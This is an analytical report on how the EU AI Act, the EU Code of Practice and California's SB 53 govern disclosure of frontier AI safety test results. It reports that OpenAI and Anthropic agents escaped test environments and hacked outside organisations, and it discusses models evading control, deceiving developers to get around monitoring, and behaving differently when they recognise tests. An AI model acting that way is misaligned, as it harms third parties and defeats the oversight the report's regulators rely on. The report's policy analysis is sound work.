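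The rule binds the authorities and leaves providers free to publish their own results. It also does not make every figure secret. A refusal rate, for instance, might be of no use to a competitor or an attacker. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure for evaluations and fines, lets the Commission disclose information that a company claims is confidential if the information is not really confidential or if there is an overriding interest in disclosure. The company first has a week to object. The Commission can use this power to inform the public in a particular case, but the power does not give journalists or researchers a right to see the results.

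### How the Commission can get more

The Commission usually starts with a request for information under Article 91. It can ask for the documents that Articles 53 and 55 require and any other information it needs to judge whether the provider complied, such as how much effort went into a test. It must state the legal basis and purpose of the request, set a deadline, and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. It may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before sending a formal request.

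If the answers are insufficient, the Commission can conduct its own evaluation of the model under Article 92. It can also do this to investigate systemic risks, for instance after an alert from the scientific panel. Under procedural rules that came into force on 10 August 2026, the Commission may request access to the model's source code, its weights and the infrastructure that runs it, and may inspect and change the state of the system while testing. It can request every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The provider must not impose technical limits that would materially impede the evaluation.

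The Commission may require the provider to switch off logging so that the provider cannot record what the evaluators do. This keeps the test questions secret, as American officials did by classifying their benchmark.

Outside experts can carry out the evaluation for the Commission. Before appointing them, the Commission must consider whether they share owners, managers or staff with a provider and whether they have had contracts with one in at least the previous 12 months. The provider can object to an expert who lacks independence or the necessary qualifications. Experts must keep what they learn confidential. An independent evaluator could therefore get better access than a developer has to give under a voluntary arrangement, but would report to the Commission, not the public.

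Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a provider to comply with its duties, to reduce a risk that an evaluation has revealed, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. In urgent cases it can act before opening formal proceedings. If there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests, the procedural rules let it order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, based on a preliminary finding that a provider has broken the law.

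Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage is higher for any company with a turnover above €500 million. The Commission can fine a company that intentionally or negligently breaks the Act's rules on general-purpose models, gives misleading information, refuses access for an evaluation or ignores a corrective measure. It must first send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages, excluding annexes. It has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. Each new step in an investigation restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years, not counting time spent in court.

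Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expects corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU*. He thinks an order to stop using a system until it complies could hurt a business more than a single fine. That seems plausible for AI developers, because their models may stay competitive for only a few months.

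The AI Office will need a large expert staff to use these powers, because access to a model's weights is of little use without people who can elicit the model's full ability. In June 2026, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The Commission was adding 38 people as enforcement began, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 people by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone.

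Engineers and contractors can use an anonymous tool to tell the AI Office what they know about a provider. Businesses that build on a model can lodge a complaint with the office if they suspect that the model's provider has broken Articles 53 to 55, but they must give their names. The general complaints tool, open to any person or organisation, does not cover those articles, so a member of the public who suspects that a company has hidden test results can write to the AI Office but cannot lodge a formal complaint.

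### Older models and the 2026 amendments

Providers that put a model on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to make it comply with the Act. The main disputes of 2025 concerned Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4, all of which were available to users before 2 August 2025. If the developers were already offering them in the EU by then, the Commission may be unable to enforce the rules for those models until most users have switched to newer ones.

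The European Parliament and Council amended the Act in July 2026 through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force three days later, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). It is best known for postponing the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, a separate category that covers uses such as recruitment and medical devices. Those rules now start in December 2027, or in August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

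The Omnibus did not delay enforcement against providers of general-purpose models. Lawfare had pointed out during the negotiations that the high-risk delay would not directly affect the powers in Articles 91 to 93. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026), written after the amendments, lists the expected powers over information, model access and corrective measures, with the same maximum fines. The Omnibus did change the AI Office's control over finished products. The Office now has exclusive responsibility for most AI systems built on a general-purpose model if the system and the model come from the same corporate group. Previously, both had to come from the same provider.

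### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers of general-purpose models. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* and Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) both reported the requests on 26 August, so the date of 29 August given by Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' articles, is too late. Mondaq's date may come from a post by Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, confirming the requests. She wrote it over the weekend of 29 and 30 August, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

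The Commission sent its questions on safety to some of the developers of the most advanced models. Virkkunen told Euractiv that it had not written to every provider, because it had already been in close contact with some of them for months. She did not name the recipients. The Commission asked how companies stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model, including how they physically protect the computers that hold it. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor a model's use after release.

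These are sensible questions to ask before reading any test results, because the AI Office has reason to discount a reassuring finding if a company gave the outside evaluator two weeks with a heavily restricted model. Virkkunen's summary does not mention requests for the scores, but the AI Office may have asked for some. Mätzler reports that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their Article 55 duties, which include testing.

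The Commission sent separate requests about copyright to more than 30 companies. It targeted developers that had not published the training summary or had not answered informal questions about copyright. The summary is the only disclosure the Act requires providers to make to the public, and many had neglected it for a year. According to Euractiv, many developers had published only sketchy information about their training data, or none.

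The AI Office called its letter a "Simple request for information". Sources differ on what happens to a company that ignores one. Euractiv says the Commission would send another request and could fine the company if it failed to answer that one. Mondaq says ignoring a request can itself lead to a fine of up to 3% of turnover. Article 101 favours Mondaq's reading because it lists failure to comply with a request under Article 91 among the grounds for a fine, although the Commission could still send a reminder first.

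The Commission can use its investigative powers before opening proceedings, so a request does not mean it has accused a company of breaking the law. Nemko's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* rightly distinguishes the August letters from a public finding that a company has done so.

### OpenAI and Anthropic

*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 14 October 2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents hacked outside organisations during the summer. Both companies had voluntarily given documents to the AI Office, but the office judged them insufficient and sent the companies requests for information. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, repeated these details from Euronews and noted that her outlet had not independently verified them.

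Commission officials said in late July that both companies had briefed them on the incidents before the news became public, and that a more formal follow-up was possible, according to a report carried by Euronext. The Commission could not compel the companies to provide more information until 2 August. It apparently used that power once voluntary cooperation fell short.

In October, Virkkunen spoke about the requests without naming the two companies. On 9 October she told the scientific panel that the security questions included whether developers run their models in environments the models cannot escape. The panel was holding a special meeting that day on loss-of-control incidents, self-improving AI systems, and whether people can still monitor what models do, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*.

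### Models used only inside a company

Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers what happened, because the agents broke out during tests. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on a model before it reaches the market. Article 3(63)'s definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. According to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, these provisions mean that the Act regulates only models on the EU market. Constantin reports that lawyers have used the research exemption to argue that the AI Office has no authority over the companies' testing.

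Recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the Act, also supports them. In the text published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, it exempts a company's own model when the company uses it for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

The same recital also contains the best-known argument for applying the obligations before release. It states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations because of the harm they could do. Article 55 supports this reading, since it requires providers to assess risks that may stem from a model's development. A duty to assess those risks would achieve little if it began only on the day of release. The duty to secure a model also makes more sense if it applies before release, since a thief can steal the weights of an unreleased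 model.

Article 2(8) does not exempt testing "in real world conditions", and the Commission could also argue that this exception applies when an agent escapes from a closed test and breaks into another company's servers. But the Act defines such testing as a trial of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and the developer in this case did not plan a trial of that kind.

The narrow reading seems stronger for a model that a company has never released. It rests on the articles, and a recital can help a court interpret an article but cannot override it. For a model already on sale in the EU, the research exemption offers much less protection, because it covers only work done before a model reaches the market. A provider cannot easily argue that its Article 55 duties lapse whenever its staff test a model that the public is using. The answer may therefore differ between models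 involved in the same incident.

The dispute matters for ordinary test results as well as for escaped agents. Developers may use their best models internally for months before selling them, and they never sell some models at all. On the narrow reading, the AI Office could not compel a developer to hand over test results for these models, even if employees were using them to write the company's software. On the broad reading, officials could ask for the results while the developer was still deciding whether to release a model, and could demand access to the model if the results worried them.

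### The position in December 2026

On 2 December 2026, more than three months after the first requests went out, Mätzler still took them as the sign that active enforcement had begun. He found that the AI Office now expected more than in its cooperative first year. Providers should by now have checked whether their models pose systemic risk, prepared their documentation, appointed a representative in the EU if they need one, and either signed the Code of Practice or found another way to comply.

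The companies' answers go to the AI Office under the Act's confidentiality rules. According to Mondaq, the Commission may in some cases publicise corrective measures against a named provider. A formal decision could therefore reveal part of what a company submitted. If the Commission is satisfied and closes its inquiries, the public may never see the answers.

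## The Model Report under the EU Code of Practice

Under the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a developer gives the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report on each model with systemic risk by the time the model reaches the market, without waiting for a request. The report contains the developer's test results and its reasons for considering the model safe enough to release. The public may get only a summary of the report, or nothing.

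### A voluntary way to comply

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025, has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter shows developers how to meet their duties under Article 55 of the AI Act. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues wrote it as independent experts appointed by the Commission, and divided it into ten commitments, each made up of numbered measures.

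Signing the Code is voluntary. The Commission and the AI Board, where member states are represented, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. But under the Code's objectives, adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance", so the AI Office could accept that a company had followed every measure and still find a breach. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, therefore overstates the benefit of signing when it describes it as a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will assume a company that follows the Code also complies with the Act.

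Signing the Code mainly affects how the Commission supervises a company. When it invited signatures, the European Commission (2025) promised that its enforcement for signatories would focus on whether they adhere to the Code. Companies that do not sign have to explain how their own methods satisfy the Act, for example by comparing them with the Code's measures. They may also get more requests for information and access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about how they work, according to Commission guidelines quoted in *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026).

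### Who has signed

In September 2026 the Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The list was longer on 1 August 2025, when Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported the first signatures.

xAI signed only the safety chapter. It has agreed to provide Model Reports like the others, but must show in some other way that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright rules. This makes little difference to safety test results. The standard form in the transparency chapter covers subjects such as a model's architecture, training data and energy use, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

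PPC Land (2025) reported that Meta refused to sign the code, citing legal uncertainties. The Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are not on the Commission's list of signatories either.

Most signatories will probably never have to write a Model Report. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have models with systemic risk, according to their statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page. The Italian telecoms company Fastweb, for instance, signed the Code but is unlikely to have such a model.

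### The case for release

Measure 7.2 requires the developer to justify in detail why the model's systemic risks are acceptable, and to state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. For example, if a developer argues that its model's knowledge of virology is acceptable because filters block dangerous questions, it should list the discovery of a reliable way around the filters as one of those conditions. The Model Report must also describe how the developer decided to proceed and whether outside evaluators influenced the decision.

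The justification depends on thresholds, which the Code calls "systemic risk tiers", that the developer has already set in its safety framework. The developer chooses where to set them, but they must be measurable and based on what a model can do, and at least one must be higher than the model has reached. The AI Office receives the full framework within five business days of the developer approving it.

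The developer must leave a safety margin when it compares a model with its thresholds. The margin allows for tests that failed to bring out the model's full ability, improvements after testing, and safeguards that users get around. The Code does not set the size of the margin.

Every signatory with a systemic-risk model must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. Three months before the Commission published the Code, OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own pre-release assessments, but by signing the Code it agreed to assess much the same risk for the EU.

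### The evidence

Measure 7.3 requires "all results of model evaluations relevant to understanding the systemic risks". For each relevant test, the developer must provide:

- the tasks, how it ran the test and how it scored the answers;
- what it did to elicit the model's full ability;
- how the scores compare with human scores, where applicable, and across model versions and test settings;
- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs, along with any particular transcripts that materially affect the understanding of a risk.

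The samples let officials check the scoring. An official might find that a model failed a hacking task because the test software crashed, or that an answer scored as a refusal contained useful instructions. But five samples are not enough to rule out such errors. If 10% of the answers were scored wrongly, there would be a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that none of the five showed the problem. With 50 samples, the chance would fall to about 0.5%. The AI Office can request a larger sample, and probably should for an important test.

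The word "relevant" gives developers some discretion. A company could decide that a worrying result came from a badly designed test and leave it out, and the AI Office might not know to ask. Measure 10.1 reduces this problem by requiring signatories to keep a detailed description of the evaluations they conducted under the chapter, including the results, for at least ten years after the model reaches the market. They must provide it on request.

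The developer must also compare the model's risks when its safeguards are in place with its risks when its full ability is elicited. This shows officials how much the case for release depends on the safeguards. If a model is dangerous without its filters, officials can concentrate on how well the developer tested them.

The Model Report also covers information that a model card may omit. The developer must describe how it uses the model to build, oversee or test other models, and how it plans to develop the model over the next six months. It must also report changes that could affect risk assessment more widely. For example, developers often monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes before answering, so the AI Office would need to know if that reasoning became harder for people to follow.

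### Delivery and updates

The developer must give the AI Office access to the Model Report by the time it places the model on the market, and may redact only what national security law requires. The office can therefore see trade secrets that the developer would remove from a public version.

The developer can deliver the report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. The developer must then promptly send an interim report with its justification for release and any wider changes in risk, but this need not include the test results. The office could therefore have the developer's justification for about three weeks before it receives the supporting evidence.

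A developer can meet the deadline by submitting the report on the day of release, and the Code does not require it to wait for the AI Office to read or approve the report. To stop a release, the office would have to use its separate powers under the Act. The deadline is still a large improvement on the voluntary commitments, which set no deadline.

Developers must update a Model Report when they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification for release. This might be a serious incident, a new tool that extends what the model can do, or a better test method. They should finish the update within "a reasonable amount of time" and send it within five business days of approving it internally. If a deliberate change to the model triggers an update, the developer must finish updating the report before releasing the new version.

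For its most capable models on the market, a developer must also send an update at least every six months. It does not have to do so in three situations:

- the model's abilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed since the last report;
- the developer will release a more capable model in less than a month;
- the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for every risk the developer has identified.

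Six months is a long time in this industry, so officials will depend mainly on developers to recognise when an earlier update is due. A developer might miss this if it stops looking for new weaknesses in a model already on sale, so the Code requires developers to monitor their models after release.

### Standards for the tests

The Code requires the tests behind a Model Report to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility.

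A test has internal validity if its results are as accurate as scientifically possible within the test setting. The developer can show this by using enough questions, keeping them out of the training data, and repeating the test with different prompts. If a model memorised the answers to a virology test during training, a high score does not show that it can solve new virology problems.

External validity concerns whether a test result predicts how the model behaves elsewhere. The developer can support it by documenting how the test differs from real use and by testing in varied environments. Evaluation awareness is a serious difficulty because a model that recognises a test may behave differently during it, and repeating the same test only measures that misleading behaviour more precisely.

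A result is reproducible if other people can obtain a consistent result with the same data, code and conditions. The developer can let an independent party repeat the test, or securely give the AI Office enough of the test material to check the result. Neither option requires publication, so a biological weapons test could be reproducible for the regulator while its questions remain secret from the public.

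The Code also requires state-of-the-art elicitation. Developers must put at least as much effort into drawing out a model's abilities as the people they are worried about could, and must give the model the tools it is likely to have in use. A test meant to rule out help for a skilled hacking group would fall short if the tester typed each question once and accepted the first answer. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares companies' disclosures with this standard. It records practices such as flexible limits on how much text a model can generate in cyber tests, and five attempts per task in tests concerning biological and other weapons.

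Testers need time and access. The Code describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods. Testers should also have adequate computing power and, where appropriate, a version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The Code does not specify how many questions a test needs or how closely it must resemble real use, so the AI Office will have to decide that case by case.

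### When a developer needs an outside evaluator

Signatories must test a model themselves and also have qualified independent evaluators test it. The Code of Practice allows two exceptions in Appendix 3.5, and a signatory that relies on either must justify this in its Model Report.

A developer is excused from outside evaluation if it fails to find a qualified evaluator despite an early search, such as a public call that stays open for 20 business days. It must then count the missing outside check as added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. This exception is sensible while few organisations can test for biological weapons risk, but a developer could make its own search fail by offering unattractive terms.

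The other exception covers models that are "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. To qualify, a model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible error or minor gains that do not materially increase the risk. It must not create any materially different risk scenario, and the developer must know of no other reason to expect a material increase in risk.

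A model that was on the market before the Commission published the Code can serve as the reference if the developer knows it well and has no reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable. Gemini 2.5 Pro was available in March 2025, so Google could in principle use it as a reference for a weaker model without having written a Model Report on it. This matters less as models improve, because a new frontier model will usually score higher than one from early 2025.

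An evaluator must be financially, operationally and managerially independent of the developer. It is unclear whether a testing firm that earns most of its income from one developer would meet this requirement. The developer must include the evaluator's report in its Model Report as far as confidentiality allows, and the evaluator keeps control over publishing its findings.

After release, the developer must also give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the "similarly safe or safer" exception applies. It cannot retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it normally cannot delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days. The public may learn more about test results from these findings than from the developer's own summary.

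### What the public receives

Measure 10.2 requires signatories to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and Model Reports, but only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". The summary of a Model Report must include "high-level descriptions" of the risk assessment results and the safety and security measures. Signatories remove anything that would weaken those measures or reveal sensitive commercial information. They do not have to publish a summary for a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model.

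The measure contains no deadline and does not expressly require scores. It also does not say whose need for the information counts. A developer could argue that publication is never necessary, because the AI Office has the full report and can assess the risk itself. But other people also have to reduce the risks. A power grid operator, for example, cannot prepare for attacks that use a model if nobody tells it that the model is unusually good at finding software flaws.

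The second reading fits the Code better. Signatories recognise in its recitals that they should interpret the measures in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risk, and the drafters are unlikely to have included a publication measure that never applied. Still, the developer makes the first decision, and the public cannot see the report that would show whether that decision was reasonable.

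An invented example shows how much the two audiences could differ. A developer gives a new model 200 questions about failed virology experiments. The model answers 51% correctly with one attempt and no tools, and 68% with five attempts and a search tool. Human experts score 30%. Because its framework sets the threshold at 75%, the developer judges the risk acceptable and releases the model with filters.

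| | What the AI Office receives | What the public receives |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 51%, 68% and the experts' 30% | Perhaps a statement that the model stayed below the threshold |
| Method | The tasks, scoring, tools and number of attempts | Nothing required |
| Samples | At least five random questions with the model's answers | Nothing required |
| Filters | A description of how they work and their limitations | A high-level description |
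| Reasons for release | The threshold, the safety margin and the conditions that would defeat the argument | A high-level description of the result |
| Outside evaluation | The evaluator's report, subject to confidentiality | Whatever the evaluator publishes |

The AI Office could see a problem with this release because extra attempts and a search tool raised the score by 17 percentage points, and the model is only 7 points below the threshold. A determined user with better tools might well push it over. Officials could ask the developer to test again with more effort or to explain why such a small margin is enough. A reader of the summary would know only that the model had passed. If the developer decided that no summary was necessary, the public would not know that there had been a test.

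### Summaries published so far

OpenAI calls its *Frontier Governance Framework* the public summary of its safety framework under the Code. The document describes how the company assesses and reduces systemic risks and protects its models. OpenAI (2026) announced it on 28 May 2026, almost ten months after the AI Act's duties began to apply. The company's older Preparedness Framework remains the basis for its approach and includes internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements.

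This satisfies the part of Measure 10.2 that concerns frameworks. The Code requires only a "summarised version" of the framework and does not list what it must contain. But a framework describes a company's procedures and does not show how a particular model scored or why the company decided to release it. The document is also the framework that California law requires OpenAI to publish, so its existence does not show whether OpenAI considered publication "necessary" under the Code.

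Anthropic has a similar document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it presents as its response to the California law. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), a post by a researcher at the AI governance institute GovAI, treats both companies' documents as attempts to meet Californian and EU requirements. Google has not created a separate document for regulators, which the researcher tentatively welcomes. The researcher criticises Google's framework, however, for promising to involve outside parties only "as needed". A member of the public who read only the framework would not learn that Google signed a Code that requires outside evaluation unless an exception applies.

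Signatories do not seem to have published anything called a Model Report summary. Google's safety reports on individual models come closest in substance. Google DeepMind says they contain its full evaluation results and its plans for reducing risks, with summaries in its model cards. If so, the reports go further than the "high-level descriptions" in Measure 10.2.

In its report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind explains how it chose its scenarios for biological and other weapons risks, using published literature, case studies, expert surveys and its own experts' judgement. It admits that its estimates of harm are highly uncertain because there is little historical data. This helps readers see that the company's view of the danger rests partly on judgement. But Google chose to publish this detail, and under Measure 10.2 another developer could publish much less.

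### Does the Code ask too much?

Meta's complaint about legal uncertainty has some basis. Terms such as "state of the art" and "appropriate" appear throughout the safety chapter, and a company cannot know in advance how the AI Office will apply them. But refusing to sign does not remove the uncertainty, because Article 55 is even less specific. A company that does not sign has to persuade the AI Office that its own methods are adequate, with fewer agreed measures to rely on.

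Another objection is the amount of work involved. CSET considers the chapter "significantly more rigorous and comprehensive than current best practices". This can be consistent with the overlap that Stelling and colleagues found between the draft Code and companies' existing documents, because they looked for published statements about each measure and did not assess whether companies complied with it. A company can have a paragraph on elicitation in its model card and still have a lot to do before its tests meet the Code's standard.

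METR (2025) published a sample framework based on the Code, which any company can copy and adapt to save some paperwork. Siméon Campos of the risk management organisation SaferAI argued in a talk, *The EU Code of Practice*, that the Code focuses on outcomes and leaves companies room to find new methods. When Anthropic announced that it would sign the Code, it similarly described flexible safety standards as compatible with innovation. Anthropic already did much of the testing the Code calls for, so its support is weaker evidence about the burden on a company that did not.

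The burden could become excessive if the Act's compute threshold is not changed. The drafting experts warned that hundreds of models might exceed 10^25 operations within a few years, although they had written the chapter for a handful of leading developers. A start-up whose model is well behind the frontier could then face rules meant for companies such as Google. Small and medium-sized companies can provide less detail in their Model Reports, but it would be better for the Commission to update the threshold or make it easier to contest, as the experts proposed.

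### Does it ask too little?

CSET objects that the limits on publication greatly reduce public scrutiny. It also points out that developers decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. A company could therefore set a high risk threshold, stay below it, and submit a complete and accurate Model Report for a model that many people would consider too dangerous.

Developers must set the threshold before they decide on a release, which CSET regards as an important constraint. They can change their frameworks later, but must give the AI Office the new version and explain what changed and why. The office would notice if a company raised a threshold shortly before releasing a model that would have crossed it. The public might not notice, because Measure 10.2 lets the company publish only a summary of the framework.

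The argument for limiting publication is that a full Model Report contains material that could help attackers, such as the known weaknesses of a model's filters. The drafters were also constrained because the Code is a way of complying with the AI Act, which does not require developers to publish safety test results. In their statement, they acknowledged "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints" but did not specify them. Neither point explains why developers should be able to withhold a score and a short account of how they obtained it, when xAI and others have published such figures without giving attackers a method.

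Because developers have to publish so little, the Code depends heavily on the AI Office. The drafting experts wanted the office's safety unit to grow to 100 people, with pay and recruitment that could attract specialists from leading developers. A year later, fewer than 50 people at the office worked on AI safety. These officials have to judge whether the evidence in each Model Report supports the developer's conclusion, and outside researchers who might spot a mistake usually cannot read the report.

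## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

As of October 2026, Congress had not passed a law requiring AI developers to disclose safety test results, so the binding American rules come from the states. California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois' SB 315 requires annual independent audits from 2028. Some bills in Congress would displace these laws, and Trump's December 2025 order sought to do the same.

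A state duty to publish also benefits people outside the state, because anyone can read a report on a company's website. When Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, he called it a blueprint for other states in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. California Attorney General Rob Bonta joined other attorneys general in urging Congress to regulate large AI models, and he has opposed three federal attempts to stop states from doing so, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

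SB 53 was California's second attempt at such a law. In 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, also by state senator Scott Wiener, because he thought a law covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. He then convened a group of experts, and Wiener based SB 53 on their report. An analysis for the California State Assembly described the new bill as much narrower and "very light-touch", relying on transparency to ensure safety. Newsom signed SB 53, but it also covers only the largest models, so his objection to SB 1047 applies to it too.

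### Which developers and risks SB 53 covers

*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold that Biden's order used. The count includes any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer can exceed the threshold by adding training to an existing model. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training a model that it intends to train past the threshold.

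Most of the important duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A well-funded start-up with few customers could therefore train one of the world's most capable models and publish almost nothing about its tests. The state's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to change these definitions.

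The law is concerned with catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
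- evade the control of its developer or user.

The second category in this definition seems to exclude attacks that people supervise, such as a power grid attack in which a criminal gang directs the model through each step. The law may therefore not cover a developer's tests of how much its model helps human hackers, although it does cover tests of autonomous hacking. The definition also omits large-scale manipulation, which signatories of the EU Code must assess.

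### The safety framework

A large developer must write a safety framework, publish it on its website and comply with it. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its use of outside evaluators, the security of unreleased model weights, and the risks of using models inside the company.

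The law lets developers decide the content of that approach. It does not limit how high they may set a threshold or specify which tests they must run. A developer could arguably satisfy the item on outside evaluators by writing that it consults them when it sees a need.

Developers must review their frameworks every year. If they make a material change, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. OpenAI could still stop assessing persuasion, as it did in 2025, but it would have to publish a justification if such a change were material to catastrophic risk. The 30-day window is a weakness because a developer could raise a threshold, release a model that would have crossed the old one, and disclose the change several weeks later.

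### The transparency report

Before or at the same time as it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, every frontier developer must publish a transparency report. The basic version contains little about safety: the release date, supported languages, intended uses, restrictions on use, and a way to contact the company. Large developers must add summaries of:

- their assessments of catastrophic risk under the framework;
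- the results of those assessments;
- the extent to which outside evaluators were involved;
- other steps they took to follow the framework.

A system card that contains this information is enough. A large developer that released a model above the compute threshold and published its test results six weeks later, as xAI did with Grok 4 in 2025, would now miss the deadline and break the law. Large developers must also publish something about the results every time they release such a model, whereas signatories of the EU Code may sometimes publish nothing.

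But SB 53 does not specify how detailed a summary must be. The hypothetical developer from the discussion of the EU Code could probably write only that it had tested its model's knowledge of virology and found it below the threshold. Readers would not learn how close the model came to the threshold, or how hard the developer had tried to bring out its full ability. The developer would have to disclose how much outsiders were involved, but not what they found.

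California's regulators get the same summary of a released model as the public, while the AI Office receives a fuller version under the EU Code. California officials who want the underlying results have to investigate the company.

### Models used inside the company

SB 53 does not require a transparency report when a developer only uses a model internally or gives it to outsiders mainly so that they can develop or evaluate it, because the law does not treat either as a release. Large developers must still send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The summaries are due every three months, or on another "reasonable schedule" that the developer chooses and reports to the office.

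The office must restrict these summaries to staff who need them. The state's public records law does not cover the summaries, so journalists cannot use it to request them. The office does not have to publish even an anonymised account of their contents.

California's law is clearer on this point than the EU's AI Act, because lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers models that a company has never sold. But the practical benefit is limited, because the office receives only a summary of whatever assessment the company made and has no express power to demand the underlying test records or stop the company from using the model.

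### Redactions and false statements

Developers may redact published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing what the redaction protects, and keep the full version for five years. Readers therefore know when something has been redacted, but a developer that publishes a summary seldom needs to redact anything because it can leave out awkward details.

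The ban on false statements is therefore at least as important. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. A company that reported a reassuring score and concealed a much worse one from a better test could violate the ban even if the published score was accurate. The company has a defence if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable under the circumstances.

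California's SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents if they report a violation, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the attorney general or a federal authority. Large developers must also let these employees report concerns anonymously within the company and give them monthly updates on its response.

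### Incident reports and penalties

Frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The reports are confidential, but from 2027 the office must send the legislature and governor an annual report with anonymised and combined information from them.

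Four kinds of event count as critical safety incidents. Three require actual harm: someone tampers with or steals a model's weights and a person is hurt or killed, a developer loses control of a model and a person is hurt or killed, or a catastrophic risk comes to pass. The fourth, which requires no injury, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. Developers do not have to report such deception if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit it.

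Under SB 53, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, depending on its severity. The penalty covers missing or inadequate documents, false statements, unreported incidents and failure to follow the framework. It applies only to large developers. Smaller developers also have duties, but SB 53 itself sets no fine for neglecting them. For a company with revenue just above $500 million, the maximum fine per violation is about 0.2% of annual revenue, while the maximum under the AI Act is at least 3%. SB 53 does not say whether each day of a continuing breach is a separate violation, which could greatly affect the total.

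### The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint

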